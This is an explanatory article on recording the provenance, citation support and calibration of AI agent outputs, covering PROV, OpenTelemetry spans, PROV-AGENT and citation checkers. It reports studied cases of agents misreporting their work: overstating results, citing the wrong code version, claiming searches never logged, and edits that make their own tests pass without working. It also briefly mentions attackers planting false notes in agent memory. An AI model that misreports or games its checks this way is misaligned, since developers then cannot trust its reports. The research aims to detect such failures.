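# Recording sources and confidence in AI agent outputs: provenance and calibration tooling

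## Agents, claims and records

AI agents search the web, read files, run programs and edit code, then report what they found or did. Provenance tools record where each statement in such a report came from, and calibration tools address how likely the statement is to be right. Both matter more as people stop watching agents work. A developer may now hand over a task, do something else, and come back to a written summary. As Yang, He and colleagues point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), that summary then serves as the main account of what changed, both for the developer and for any agent that resumes the work. They compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with logs of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

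### What an agent is and what it leaves behind

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it, a fragment at a time. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a vast body of text well. The parameters then contain much of the information in that text, but no labels for the documents it came from. Patterns.dev's *AI Field Guide* contrasts a model alone, which only returns text, with an agent, which is the system around the model and can use tools, take in the results, track progress and stop once it has met the goal. Willison (2025) gives a shorter definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model.

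In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request, for instance to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software called the agent harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. By the time it writes the final answer, the user's instruction, a web page, the output of a test and the model's own earlier guesses are all in one long text, and nothing in the loop forces the model to distinguish them in its answer.

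A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final output. The trace is the stored record of the run's prompts, tool calls, tool outputs, messages and results. Both are distinct from the state of the world after the run. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The trace contains that statement, but someone has to check the booking database to find out whether the reservation exists.

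A claim is one statement in the output that a reader can judge true or false by itself. "I fixed the time-zone error and the tests pass" holds two claims, and one may be true while the other is false. A source is whatever a claim supposedly rests on, such as a document, a tool output, a note the agent saved in an earlier run, or the model's training. The word "supposedly" is needed because an agent can name a source it never used.

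### One bug fix, six kinds of claim

An invented example illustrates the differences. Users complain that a website logs them out moments after they sign in, and a developer gives the problem to a coding agent. The agent reads the Python code and concludes that the site compares each session's expiry time, which a library supplies in UTC (the world's reference time), with the server's local time. If the agent is right, a session that opens at 12:00 UTC and lasts half an hour expires at 12:30 UTC, but the clock on a server two hours ahead of UTC already reads 14:00 when the session opens, so the site treats it as expired. The agent rewrites the comparison, runs the tests and reports five things, (a) to (e). Its diagnosis also depends on a sixth, (f), which it never looked up.

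| | Claim | What it rests on | Record that a reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The cause is a time-zone error | An inference from reading code | The lines that the agent read, its stated reasoning, and any observation that rules out other causes |
| (b) | The library's documentation says that timestamps are in UTC | A retrieved web page | The address, the passage, the library version and the date of retrieval |
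| (c) | It changed 12 lines in one file | The agent's own edits | An edit log that compares the file before and after |
| (d) | All 48 tests pass | A tool output | The command, its full output and the version of the code that ran |
| (e) | It is 90% confident that the bug is fixed | A forecast | The exact event, the probability and, later, what happened |
| (f) | Python's clock function returns local time unless the program names a zone | The model's training | There is no document to point to; at most, a note that the claim came from memory |

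The edit count is the easiest claim to check, because software can compare the two versions of the file and count the changed lines without querying the model. Agents still get such counts wrong. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. The directory listing showed 10, so anyone with that record can correct the error.

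Test results also come from software, but a record for (d) has to identify the code that ran as well as the number of tests that passed. Another agent in the same collection pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to an older version of the code, and the new one had not yet started. *Introducing Codex* (2025) shows that OpenAI's coding agent launched with instructions to cite file and line numbers for code changes and lines of terminal output for test results. The model writes these citations itself, so the reader still has to check them.

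48 passing tests are weaker evidence that a bug is fixed than they seem. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the real service. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes a subtler problem, which is that the code an agent edits can affect the result of its own test. For example, a user may ask for a working "flush" command, which forces waiting data out at once. If the agent makes every write operation flush automatically, a test that looks for a flush will pass, but the command may still have no effect.

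Most of the trouble seems to arise at this step. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents conceded or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of them overstated what the work had achieved. Misreported observations made up 13%, faulty technical explanations 12%, and evidence attributed to the wrong source, object or version 8%, with a little overlap. Users probably notice a failing feature sooner than a citation that doesn't fit, so the true difference may be smaller. A forecast such as (e) at least makes the gap explicit, but it is of little use until someone defines "the bug is fixed" (for example, the tests pass, the users who complained can stay logged in, or nobody complains for a month) and later checks whether that happened.

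The diagnosis, (a), is harder to document. The trace shows which files the agent opened and what reasoning it wrote down, but neither isolates a cause. For the login bug, the missing observation would be easy to get by running the old code on a server set to UTC and seeing whether the fault disappears. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, notes that a stated rationale is itself text that the model produced. It is not an observation of the computation that led to the answer.

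Claim (f) is true, and any Python programmer could confirm it, but the agent cannot produce the document it learned this from. A later search may find a page that supports the claim, but that page would be a new source, not the claim's origin. Asking the model where it got an answer only produces another claim. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) calls such a reply a source report and treats it as a statement about how the answer came about, which can be wrong like any other statement.

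The difficulty also applies to (b). If the library is popular, its documentation was probably in the training data, and the model could have written the sentence about UTC without reading the page the agent had just fetched. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) discusses how reading and recall can produce identical text when memory and the retrieved page agree, so the text alone can't show which one produced it.

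### What a correct answer leaves open

If the login page works again, the agent's forecast was right, but its diagnosis may still be wrong. The real cause might have been a session limit of a few seconds, and the 12 new lines that rewrote the comparison also happened to restore the limit to half an hour. The developer might then look for time-zone errors that do not exist.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make errors while searching for answers to hard questions. The study ran 465 tasks on three models from 2025, each in two agent frameworks, for 2,790 runs in all. Reviewers divided every trace into segments and marked those where the agent introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its path to the answer. They marked at least one segment in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful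 ones. Newer models may well have a lower rate, but a right answer would still not show whether its run contained such an error.

In one case, the task was to find the title of an essay on a 19th-century war by a historian who later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. The main agent delegated the search to a second agent, which named a historian and reported seven matching talks. The trace contains no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed are not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the claim, added that it had verified every condition, and gave the correct title. A grader who saw only the title would give full marks. A grader who also had the trace could not tell from the missing entries whether the second agent never searched or the software failed to log its searches.

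### When one agent reads another's report

The unsupported claim did no visible damage in that case, but it can do more when further work builds on it. For example, a second coding agent might read the login report and convert all the time comparisons in the site's billing code to prevent similar trouble. If the diagnosis was wrong, the second agent may break working code. Its report will also cite the first, so the developer will have two reports that agree but rely on the same guess.

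*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases where one agent passes on a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid input. Two of the conditions it says make these failures more likely are common in practice: agents hand over results in free prose, where a wrong statement can look like a right one, and agents all run on the same model and so share its blind spots. Errors can do more damage in long loops. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) describe a metal 3D printer whose control settings an agent chooses layer by layer, sometimes over thousands of layers. Each decision feeds into the next, so a single bad choice could affect the rest of the part. They wanted a record that would show where wrong data entered and which decisions it then passed through.

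The evidence is mixed on how far errors spread between agents in practice. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted false information in multi-agent question-answering systems and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without it. When every agent received the error through a shared input, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested chains of three agents, where each revised the previous output, and found that a score for unsupported content dropped from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions may have removed some true statements along with the doubtful ones.

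Errors can spread between agents but don't always, and in these tests a bad input shared by all the agents was the larger danger. A plausible explanation is that agents with accurate information can outvote or correct a misinformed one, which is impossible when they have all read the same false page. If so, agreement between agents is weak evidence until a reader knows whether they had separate sources, which the final answer does not show.

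### Four questions about one claim

People who ask whether a report is "well sourced" often treat separate questions as one. The claim about UTC is a good test because those questions can have different answers for it.

Suppose an agent searches, opens the documentation and, some steps later, writes that timestamps are in UTC. Software can log most of this history, including when the agent opened the page, ideally with distinct types of link between each output and the steps behind it. The log cannot settle whether the page supports the claim, so a person or another model has to read the passage and judge whether it gives good reason to believe that timestamps are in UTC. The page influenced the claim only if the agent would have written something else had the page been missing or different. If the model had already learned the answer in training, the page may fully support the claim without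 having influenced it.

Conversely, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything, an example Wang and colleagues give in their survey of agent traces.

A claim can be wrong even if the agent read, used and quoted its source correctly, because the page may describe an older version of the library. Confidence is a stated probability that a claim is true or that a task has succeeded. Calibration is agreement between these probabilities and actual outcomes, so that claims given 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. Researchers have several scores for calibration, and all of them need many forecasts. A single login fix can hold or fail under a well-calibrated 90% forecast. But if the developer keeps a hundred 90% forecasts from the same agent and only sixty of the fixes hold, the agent was overconfident.

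## Provenance: how an output was produced

The harness handles every file, web page and test result before the model reads it, so software can record much of how an agent reached a claim. The simplest record is a log, which lists events in order. A log of the login fix might show that the agent opened a file at 10:02, fetched the library's documentation at 10:03, changed 12 lines at 10:06 and ran the tests at 10:07.

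A reader of this log still has to guess how the events relate, and their order can mislead. For the live service that an agent wrongly reported as "deployed and healthy", a log would probably list the new code before the healthy result, although that result came from the old code.

Execution provenance is a structured record of how an output was produced. It links each artifact, such as a file, a web page or a sentence in the report, to the step that made it and the steps that used it. If the health check had included a link to the version of the code it examined, the developer could have seen the mistake immediately.

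### Entities, activities and agents

Most work on agent provenance builds on the PROV data model, a web standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, before language-model agents existed. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people that produced a piece of data, which others can use to judge the data's quality or reliability.

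An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity, such as a test run, happens over a period of time and acts on entities. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, defines an agent as something that is responsible for an activity or for the existence of an entity. An agent could be a person, an organisation or a program, so both the developer and the coding agent in the login fix would count as PROV agents.

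Provenance records rely mainly on three kinds of link. Usage connects an activity to an entity it consumed, generation connects an entity to the activity that produced it, and derivation connects an entity to an earlier one it came from. In the login fix, the edit used the old file and generated the new one, and the new file derives from the old. Other links record who was responsible for an entity or activity and who acted on whose behalf.

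PROV has no relation for recording that one entity gives good reason to believe another. The documentation page and the agent's sentence about UTC are both entities, and the closest PROV relation records only that the sentence was derived from the page, which would also be true if the sentence misreported the page.

### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what happens inside running software, is built around the span, a record of one timed operation with a name, a start, an end and a set of attributes. A span can record which span started it, so the spans of one job form a tree, called a trace. For the login fix, a span for the whole run would sit at the top, with the model calls, file reads and test command beneath it. The tree shows which operation started which, but it shows which data went into an operation only if the attributes contain that data.

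Different programs can only share such records if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each model call, whether the model answers or requests a tool, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one for a call to an agent. Each agent span must include the operation type and model provider, and should include the agent's name and version and a conversation identifier where available. The recommended attributes include the number of input and output tokens (fragments of text).

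Software records the text of instructions and messages only if someone turns this on, because, as OpenTelemetry warns, the text is likely to contain personal data. A default trace of the login fix could therefore show nine model calls and their token counts, but none of the text the agent read or wrote. Someone could use that trace to find a slow step, but not to check a claim. Anyone who wants provenance from these traces has to record the text and decide who may read it and for how long.

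The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company's review of the releases, lists additions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including an event for evaluation results, a span for document retrieval and conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions in May, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers of the old pages there. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reported that the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August.

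Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions renamed the attribute that identifies the model provider, and OpenTelemetry says programs that followed earlier versions should not switch by default. Searching old traces for the new name can therefore miss runs that an older program recorded. Coverage is also uneven because someone has to write the recording code for each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which a team of AI agents does much of this work and engineers review the plan and the resulting code.

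### Nine relations and three origins

PROV and OpenTelemetry both omit most of what a reader would want to know about the content of a claim. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues extend PROV to cover this information. They first separate artifacts, which have content that can be compared with other content, from occurrences, which have an actor and a time interval and are identified by the fact that they happened. A log entry such as "ran tests, 48 passed" mixes the two, so it becomes two linked nodes in a provenance graph, the test run and its output.

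The survey then defines nine relations in four families, according to the kind of evidence that establishes each one.

| Family | Relation | It holds when | How a record can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use | The harness supplied the artifact to the step | Instrumented |
| | Generate | The step produced the artifact | Instrumented |
| | Update | A new artifact replaces an older one in the same place, such as a file or memory slot | Instrumented if the store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
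| Derivation | Derive | One artifact's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | Inferred or declared |
| Causal | Trigger | The step happened because of it | Instrumented if the harness starts the step automatically, otherwise inferred |
| | Depend-on | Without it, the step would have had different inputs or behaved differently | Inferred |
| Semantic | Support | Taking the source as true makes the claim well founded, to a threshold fixed in advance | Inferred or declared |
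| | Contradict | The two contents cannot both be true | Inferred or declared |
| | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes a claim, memory or planned step unusable | Inferred or declared |

The last column gives each link's origin, which is instrumented, inferred or declared. The software running the agent logs instrumented links as events happen. Inferred links are judgements that a person or a model makes afterwards, sometimes by rerunning the agent under changed conditions. Declared links are the agent's own claims, such as a citation to a page. Wang and colleagues regard declared links as the weakest and count an agent's stated reasons among them. A single graph usually mixes all three kinds, so they advise against giving one accuracy figure for the whole graph.

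Of the nine relations, three come unchanged from PROV, four are stricter versions of PROV links, and only Support and Contradict are wholly new. The number is partly a design choice, since according to the survey, a single "influence" link with a required label stating its type would hold the same information. The authors chose and coded the 71 works themselves, without an independent second coder, so their counts of what existing systems can do are less certain than the definitions.

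### The login fix as a graph

A small graph of the login fix needs four occurrences: the agent forms its diagnosis, edits the file, runs the tests and writes the report. The artifacts are the old file, the documentation page, the diagnosis, the new file, the test output and the claims in the report. The links between them have different origins.

| Link | Origin | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
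| The diagnosis step used the old file and the documentation page | Instrumented | The harness put both into the model's input |
| The diagnosis step generated the diagnosis | Instrumented | The harness stored the model's output |
| The diagnosis triggered the edit | Inferred | The model chose to act on it, so someone would have to rerun the step without it |
| The edit generated the new file, which updates the old one | Instrumented | Version control keeps both |
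| The test run used the new file | Instrumented | The harness noted which version of the code was on disk |
| The test run generated the test output, and the report step used it | Instrumented | The harness ran the command and passed the result on |
| "All 48 tests pass" derives from the test output | Inferred | Someone compares the two texts |
| The documentation page supports "timestamps are in UTC" | Declared, then inferred | The agent cites the page, and later a reader checks the passage |
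| The edit depends on the documentation page | Inferred | Someone reruns the step without the page |

The claim that Python's clock function returns local time would link only to the step that generated it. Because no source is linked, a reader can infer that the claim probably came from the model's training.

The graph has no Support link from the test output to "the bug is fixed". Whether it should have one depends on the threshold for sufficient evidence. A reviewer who accepts any passing tests would add the link, but one who wants to see a user stay logged in would not. Reviewers who haven't agreed on a threshold will produce different graphs from the same run.

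The first row shows why a log can't establish that a source justified a claim: "Used" means only that the harness delivered the page to the model. Most of what a harness delivers is carried over from earlier in the conversation. If an agent makes 50 model calls with one tool result between consecutive calls, and every call includes all the earlier results, the run contains 1,225 Use links, few of which will matter to any particular sentence.

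Whether a passage supports a claim depends on the content of both, not on what the agent did, so more detailed logging doesn't help establish support. For agents that auditors will have to check, Wang and colleagues recommend logging at the level of steps and spending the rest of the budget on the means to rerun steps with a source removed and on written rules for the people or models who judge support. Both appear more useful than a token-by-token log, which would be expensive and still wouldn't show whether a source influenced the output or supports the claim.

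### PROV-AGENT: one graph for agents and everything around them

Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT for scientific workflows that combine AI agents with instruments and simulations. Some agent frameworks already record prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the workflow, so nobody can trace a bad answer to the results it affected. PROV-AGENT records prompts and responses in the same PROV graph as the rest of the workflow.

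It does this by adding a few types to the standard. An AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and tool executions and model calls are kinds of activity. Each model call uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the agent. If a tool calls a model, the graph links the tool execution to that call. An agent's decision is ordinary data, like a sensor reading, and can be the input to any later step. The graph also records where each task ran and how heavily it used the machine.

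To capture all this, the team extended Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A developer adds a one-line "decorator" above each tool's function, and Flowcept then records the inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. The developer also wraps the model in a Flowcept object, which stores every prompt and response with the model's settings and, optionally, the response time. Flowcept writes these records rather than the agent, so the links are instrumented. But a developer who forgets the decorator on one tool leaves a gap in the records.

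The evaluation was based on the metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In the design, sensors collect data at the printer (the "edge" of the network), a physics model and the agent's tools run on a supercomputer, and the language model, GPT-4o, runs in the cloud. For each layer, the physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings, another program scores them, and the agent chooses one, using its previous decision as one of the inputs. The team tested a workflow that imitates this process because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

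They showed that a user could put five kinds of query to the graph:

- What is the complete history of a decision, back to the first sensor data and the experiment's setup?
- What did the agent decide at layer 2, which scores did it have, and what was its reasoning?
- Which prompt and response lie behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later activities?
- Where did bad data come from, and where did it go?

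An instrumented graph can answer the first and third questions well because they only require retrieval. For the agent's reasoning, the query returns the text of the model's response, which is a declared reason. The graph doesn't hold enough information to fully answer the fourth question. The query follows use and generation links forward, and every decision uses the one before, so for a decision at layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print it returns all 998 later decisions. Some of them might have been the same whatever happened at layer 2, so they are only candidates to check, and narrowing them down would require a test of dependence.

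The last query can be used only after someone notices a faulty decision. The graph then shows what lay upstream and downstream of it. This could save an engineer a great deal of searching, but Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and give no figures for time saved, missing links or recording overhead. Flowcept also has a chat window where users can ask about the records in plain English. This is convenient, but another AI agent writes the answers, so they need checking against the database.

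### What general tracing tools store

Most developers encounter these ideas through a general tracing product. MLflow and Langfuse began as open-source projects, and LangSmith began as a commercial service from the company behind the LangChain agent framework. All three store a run as a tree of steps, with the input, output and timing of each. This structure is much closer to OpenTelemetry's spans than to a graph with typed links between artifacts.

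What a tool can store depends on where it runs in the system. A gateway is a service that passes requests from many applications to model providers. Wang of TrueFoundry explains that the company's commercial gateway can record which model an application requested, which one answered, how long it took and what it cost, but not the planning and tool use that happen elsewhere. In the login fix, a gateway would receive the test output only as text in the next request to the model and would have no record of the command that produced it, while a harness could record both the command and its output.

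| Tool | Type | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Open standard | Nested, timed operations with model names and token counts, and text if someone switches it on |
| TrueFoundry AI Gateway | Commercial | Model requests that pass through it, with routing, timing, tokens and cost; users can leave the text out of exported records |
| TrueForge | Open-source harness | Sessions, turns and events, including model messages, tool responses and human approvals |
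| AgentOps | Research design | Artifacts from the whole life of an agent, and the relationships among them |
| AgentTrace | Research design | Separate operational, cognitive and contextual logs |
| Flowcept with PROV-AGENT | Open source | Typed links among prompts, responses, tool runs, data and machines |

None of these tools checks whether a source supports a claim, though some can store the result of such a check. OpenTelemetry's evaluation event has fields for a score, a label and an explanation. A citation checker could store its result there, next to the model call that wrote the sentence, so that the same trace would hold both the inferred link and the instrumented ones. Wang and colleagues' survey found few systems that combine the two. Those that judge support mostly look at retrieved documents and final answers, while readers of recorded runs usually have to work out support themselves.

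### Detail and cost

A record can describe a run as a whole, or each step, tool call, value passed to a tool, claim or token in it. More detailed records take more storage, expose more private data and give reviewers more to label. The right level of detail depends on what could go wrong. For an assistant that answers questions from a set of documents, links from claims to passages may be enough. For an agent that sends email, someone may need to know whether the recipient's address came from the user or from a web page. A record of tool calls alone would show only that the agent read the page and later sent a message.

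How much a tool stores depends heavily on how it handles repetition, because each model call usually includes the whole conversation. If a run has 50 calls and the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens each time, a tool that saves the full input of every call will store 2.55 million tokens. A tool that saves each message once and refers back to it will store 100,000. However, saving messages separately can make them harder to use. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry's earlier design recorded a separate event for each message, and long conversations produced so many events that they were painful to query and correlate.

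Privacy problems are harder to solve with engineering, because the most useful parts of the record are often the most sensitive. For example, the source for a claim about a customer is likely to be that customer's file. A tool can filter or shorten the text, but each cut may remove something that a later reader needs to judge a claim.

### Notes that outlive the run

Many agents save notes for later runs, but the trace of a later run doesn't show where a note came from. Suppose the coding agent saves "the login library returns UTC" and, a year later, a different agent reads the note while working on the billing system. The library may have changed since the note was written, and the second agent's trace will show only that it retrieved the note.

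Wang and colleagues propose recording a note's origin when the agent writes it. Each note would include its source and date, the agent that wrote it, the evidence for it, how the agent transformed that evidence, a confidence level and any later revisions. They would also separate raw observations from facts the agent extracted and from its inferences. This separation is particularly useful for the login fix, where "the library returns UTC" came from a web page and "the cause was a time-zone error" was the agent's guess, but both look equally reliable in a notes file that doesn't record their origins.

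The nine relations help keep the history clear. If the agent overwrites a note, the new version updates the old. If it writes a summary in a new place, the summary derives from the note and both remain. If the note turns out to be wrong, an Invalidate link marks it as unusable but leaves it in the graph. Readers can then still find the claims and actions that used the note, which they couldn't do if it were deleted.

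Existing memory systems do only part of this. Wang and colleagues compared seven, including MemGPT, Mem0 and A-MEM, and found that all of them kept at least partial records of writing and retrieval. None fully handled conflicts between notes or checked notes against their evidence. The only systems that did either fully were security tools that watch an agent's memory from outside to stop untrusted text from influencing its actions. Security researchers have gone further here than the designers of memory systems, who have mainly aimed for recall and personalisation, perhaps because an attacker who plants a false note can affect many later runs.

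### Finding the agent in a cloud log

An agent that works on cloud systems also leaves traces outside its harness. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a service called CloudTrail that logs the requests users and programs send to an account. A coding agent on a developer's laptop normally acts with the developer's credentials, so the log attributes its actions to the developer. If a store of files is deleted, an administrator can find out whose credentials were used, but not whether a person or an agent used them.

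Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrated a way to identify which agent is acting in AWS on a user's behalf. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Amp put a session or thread identifier in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. When something on the laptop requests AWS credentials, a small program reads these variables and sends what it finds to an identity service. A feature of macOS 27 lets that service verify that the message came from an untampered copy of the program. A new AWS feature then copies the details into the CloudTrail log. Steele's sample entry names the user as "aidan" and the agent as "amp", and gives the session identifier and the laptop's serial number.

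The identifier links two otherwise separate records. An administrator can start from the deleted files, find the session that deleted them, and open its trace to see the instruction and steps that led to the deletion. In the graph of the run, the deletion becomes another occurrence with an instrumented link.

That link depends on the environment variables. The macOS check proves that the program is genuine, but the program reads values that an agent could remove before starting it. Steele describes the detection as "best-effort" and intends it as an operational aid rather than a security control. The code is a demonstration written entirely by AI, and Steele has not reviewed it closely. The sample entry includes a field that records the environment as the source of evidence for the agent's identity. This field would be worth copying elsewhere because it lets a reader see how the label arose.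 If an entry names no agent, a person may have acted, or an agent may have started the program without its usual variables.

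## Support: whether a cited source backs the claim

A trace can show that the agent fetched a page, but not that the page supports the claim. To judge support, a reader assumes the source is correct and asks whether it would then justify the claim.

Most automatic checkers require the source to entail the claim, which means the claim must be true whenever the source is. By that standard, the 48 passing tests in the login fix don't support the claim that the bug is fixed.

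### Working links, relevance, support and truth

A working link shows only that a page exists, and a relevant page may cover the claim's subject without supporting the claim. A source can also fully support a claim that is false. The table applies these distinctions to the claim "The library returns timestamps in UTC", with a separate invented case in each row.

| What the agent cites | Link opens | Relevant | Supports the claim | Claim is true |
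|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page that the library's developers have deleted | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| A guide to the library's sessions, with nothing about time zones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation that gives UTC as a default, which a site can change | Yes | Yes | No | Only on sites that keep the default |
| Documentation for an old version that used UTC, when the current one uses local time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
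| Current documentation that gives UTC without exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the default setting example, the agent's paraphrase dropped a qualifier. A reader can detect this by looking for a case where the source is right and the claim is wrong, such as a site whose developers changed the default. A hurried reader would probably accept the citation, since the wording is close and the claim holds for most sites.

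Some claims are supported only by two sources together. Suppose the agent writes that the library's timestamps run two hours behind the server's clock. It cites the library's documentation, which specifies UTC, and the server's settings, which specify a time zone two hours ahead of UTC. A checker that tests each citation separately would wrongly reject both, because neither source entails the claim alone.

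The outdated documentation backs a false claim, and a support check cannot reveal this, so someone has to assess the source separately. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four chat assistants on 100 claims across five topics that attract misinformation. It scored how credible the sources were apart from how well the answers matched them. Perplexity had the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable sources on sensitive topics. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source should suit the reader's purpose. For example, a genuine medical study may support a claim but concern a different group of patients.

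The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage, and the source's reliability.

### How agents and tools attach citations

The simplest method is for the model to write citations along with the answer, as OpenAI's Codex did at launch with file and line numbers. These declared links can name the wrong page or contain an invented address. Another method uses an interface that links parts of the output to passages in documents the model received. Other systems write the answer first and then search for sources, which can attach a citation to a fact that came from the model's training. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saxena and colleagues compared citing while writing with citing afterwards in 2025 and found a trade-off, with neither method doing best on both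 the share of claims with citations and the correctness of those citations.

Anthropic's *Citations* documents an interface of the second kind for its Claude models. When a developer supplies documents and turns citations on, the software divides each document into sentences. Claude writes its answer with references in a fixed internal format. The software then converts each reference into the quoted passage and its position, which is a range of characters in plain text or a range of pages in a PDF. Claude doesn't retype the passage, so it can't misquote it. In May 2026, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents.

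That guarantee covers where the passage is, not whether it backs the claim. Claude chooses which sentences to cite, so the quotation is exact, but the link between it and the claim is only Claude's assertion. Citations can also be missing. Developers can give Claude extra information about a document, such as the version of the library it describes, in a field that Claude reads but can't cite. Developers who ask for an answer only in JSON may get few citations or none, so Anthropic tells them to check that each value has one. Anthropic's *search results* explains that the same system can cite results from an agent's own search tools.

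OpenAI's web search tool returns annotations that link part of the answer to the title and address of a web page. Google's Gemini models return "grounding metadata". *How to understand the JSON returned from Gemini with respect to citations*, a forum post by a developer who used Gemini 1.5 Pro with a private collection of documents, describes two lists in this metadata. One gives the title and address of each retrieved document, and the other connects the model's text to those documents. The developer found Google's documentation "sparse and unclear".

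Google also sells a separate check for finished text, described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant passages and giving them to a model before it answers). A developer sends the text with up to 200 reference passages, and the service returns citations and a support score in under half a second. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of claims that the passages back. The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly backed sentence as unsupported. The developer can also set a threshold for citations, 0.6 by default, and a higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations.

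The documentation illustrates the scores with answers about the film *Titanic*. One answer names the right director but gives the stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet, and it scores 0.54. The sentence about the stars gets no citation because Pitt wasn't in the film, even though Winslet was. Another answer scores 0.99 even though its citation for the release year, 1997, leads to a passage that doesn't contain the year. A second passage does, so the claim has support, but a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find it. This may be a mistake in the documentation, but even if it is, a score for the whole answer doesn't establish that each citation is right.

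*pydantic-ai-provenance* is an open-source add-on for Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents. It labels the results of tools that the developer lists as sources, and the model can put a label after each claim. It also stores tool calls and responses in a graph and carries the labels from one agent to another. To verify a citation, it measures how many words the claim and the source share, giving more weight to rare words. Developers can also have a model judge whether the source entails the claim. This is useful because word overlap is closer to a test of relevance than of support. For example, "timestamps are in UTC" and "timestamps are not in UTC" share nearly all their words.

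### Checking a citation step by step

Most automatic checks split the answer into claims, fetch the cited source and judge whether the source entails each claim.

Software can split an answer into sentences without a model, but a sentence may contain several claims, so the score depends on whether sentences or facts are counted. In the answer about Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet, one of the two sentences is supported, but two of the three facts are. Splitting an answer into facts also shows which part of a sentence is unsupported. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits medical answers this way so that each fact can be checked and corrected separately. However, splitting can remove necessary context. For example, "It was released in 1997" can't be checked without the sentence before it.

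The checker also has to decide which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Many people cite this way, but if an agent meant the citation to cover only the last sentence, the checker will mark the earlier ones as unsupported. Checkers usually skip sentences that need no source, such as "Here is what I found".

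A checker can download the cited page again, but the page may have changed, moved or gone behind a paywall. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) takes the source text from the agent's trace instead, so the claim is judged against what the agent received. This works only if the trace stores the page's text as well as its address.

Another language model usually does the last step. It receives the claim, the source text and written instructions, and answers yes or no with a reason. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a report describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, as a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums. Smaller, specialised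 models can also judge entailment. They return a probability, and the researcher chooses a cut-off, often 0.5.

Some audits compare every claim with every source. *DeepTRACE* builds two grids, one showing which sources the answer cites for each statement and the other showing which sources support it. Comparing them can distinguish a statement that no source supports from one supported by a source the answer cites elsewhere.

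### Citation recall and precision

The usual scores, citation recall and citation precision, come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations taken together. A claim with no citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation counts as relevant if the claim is fully supported and the citation either supports it alone or adds support that the others lack.

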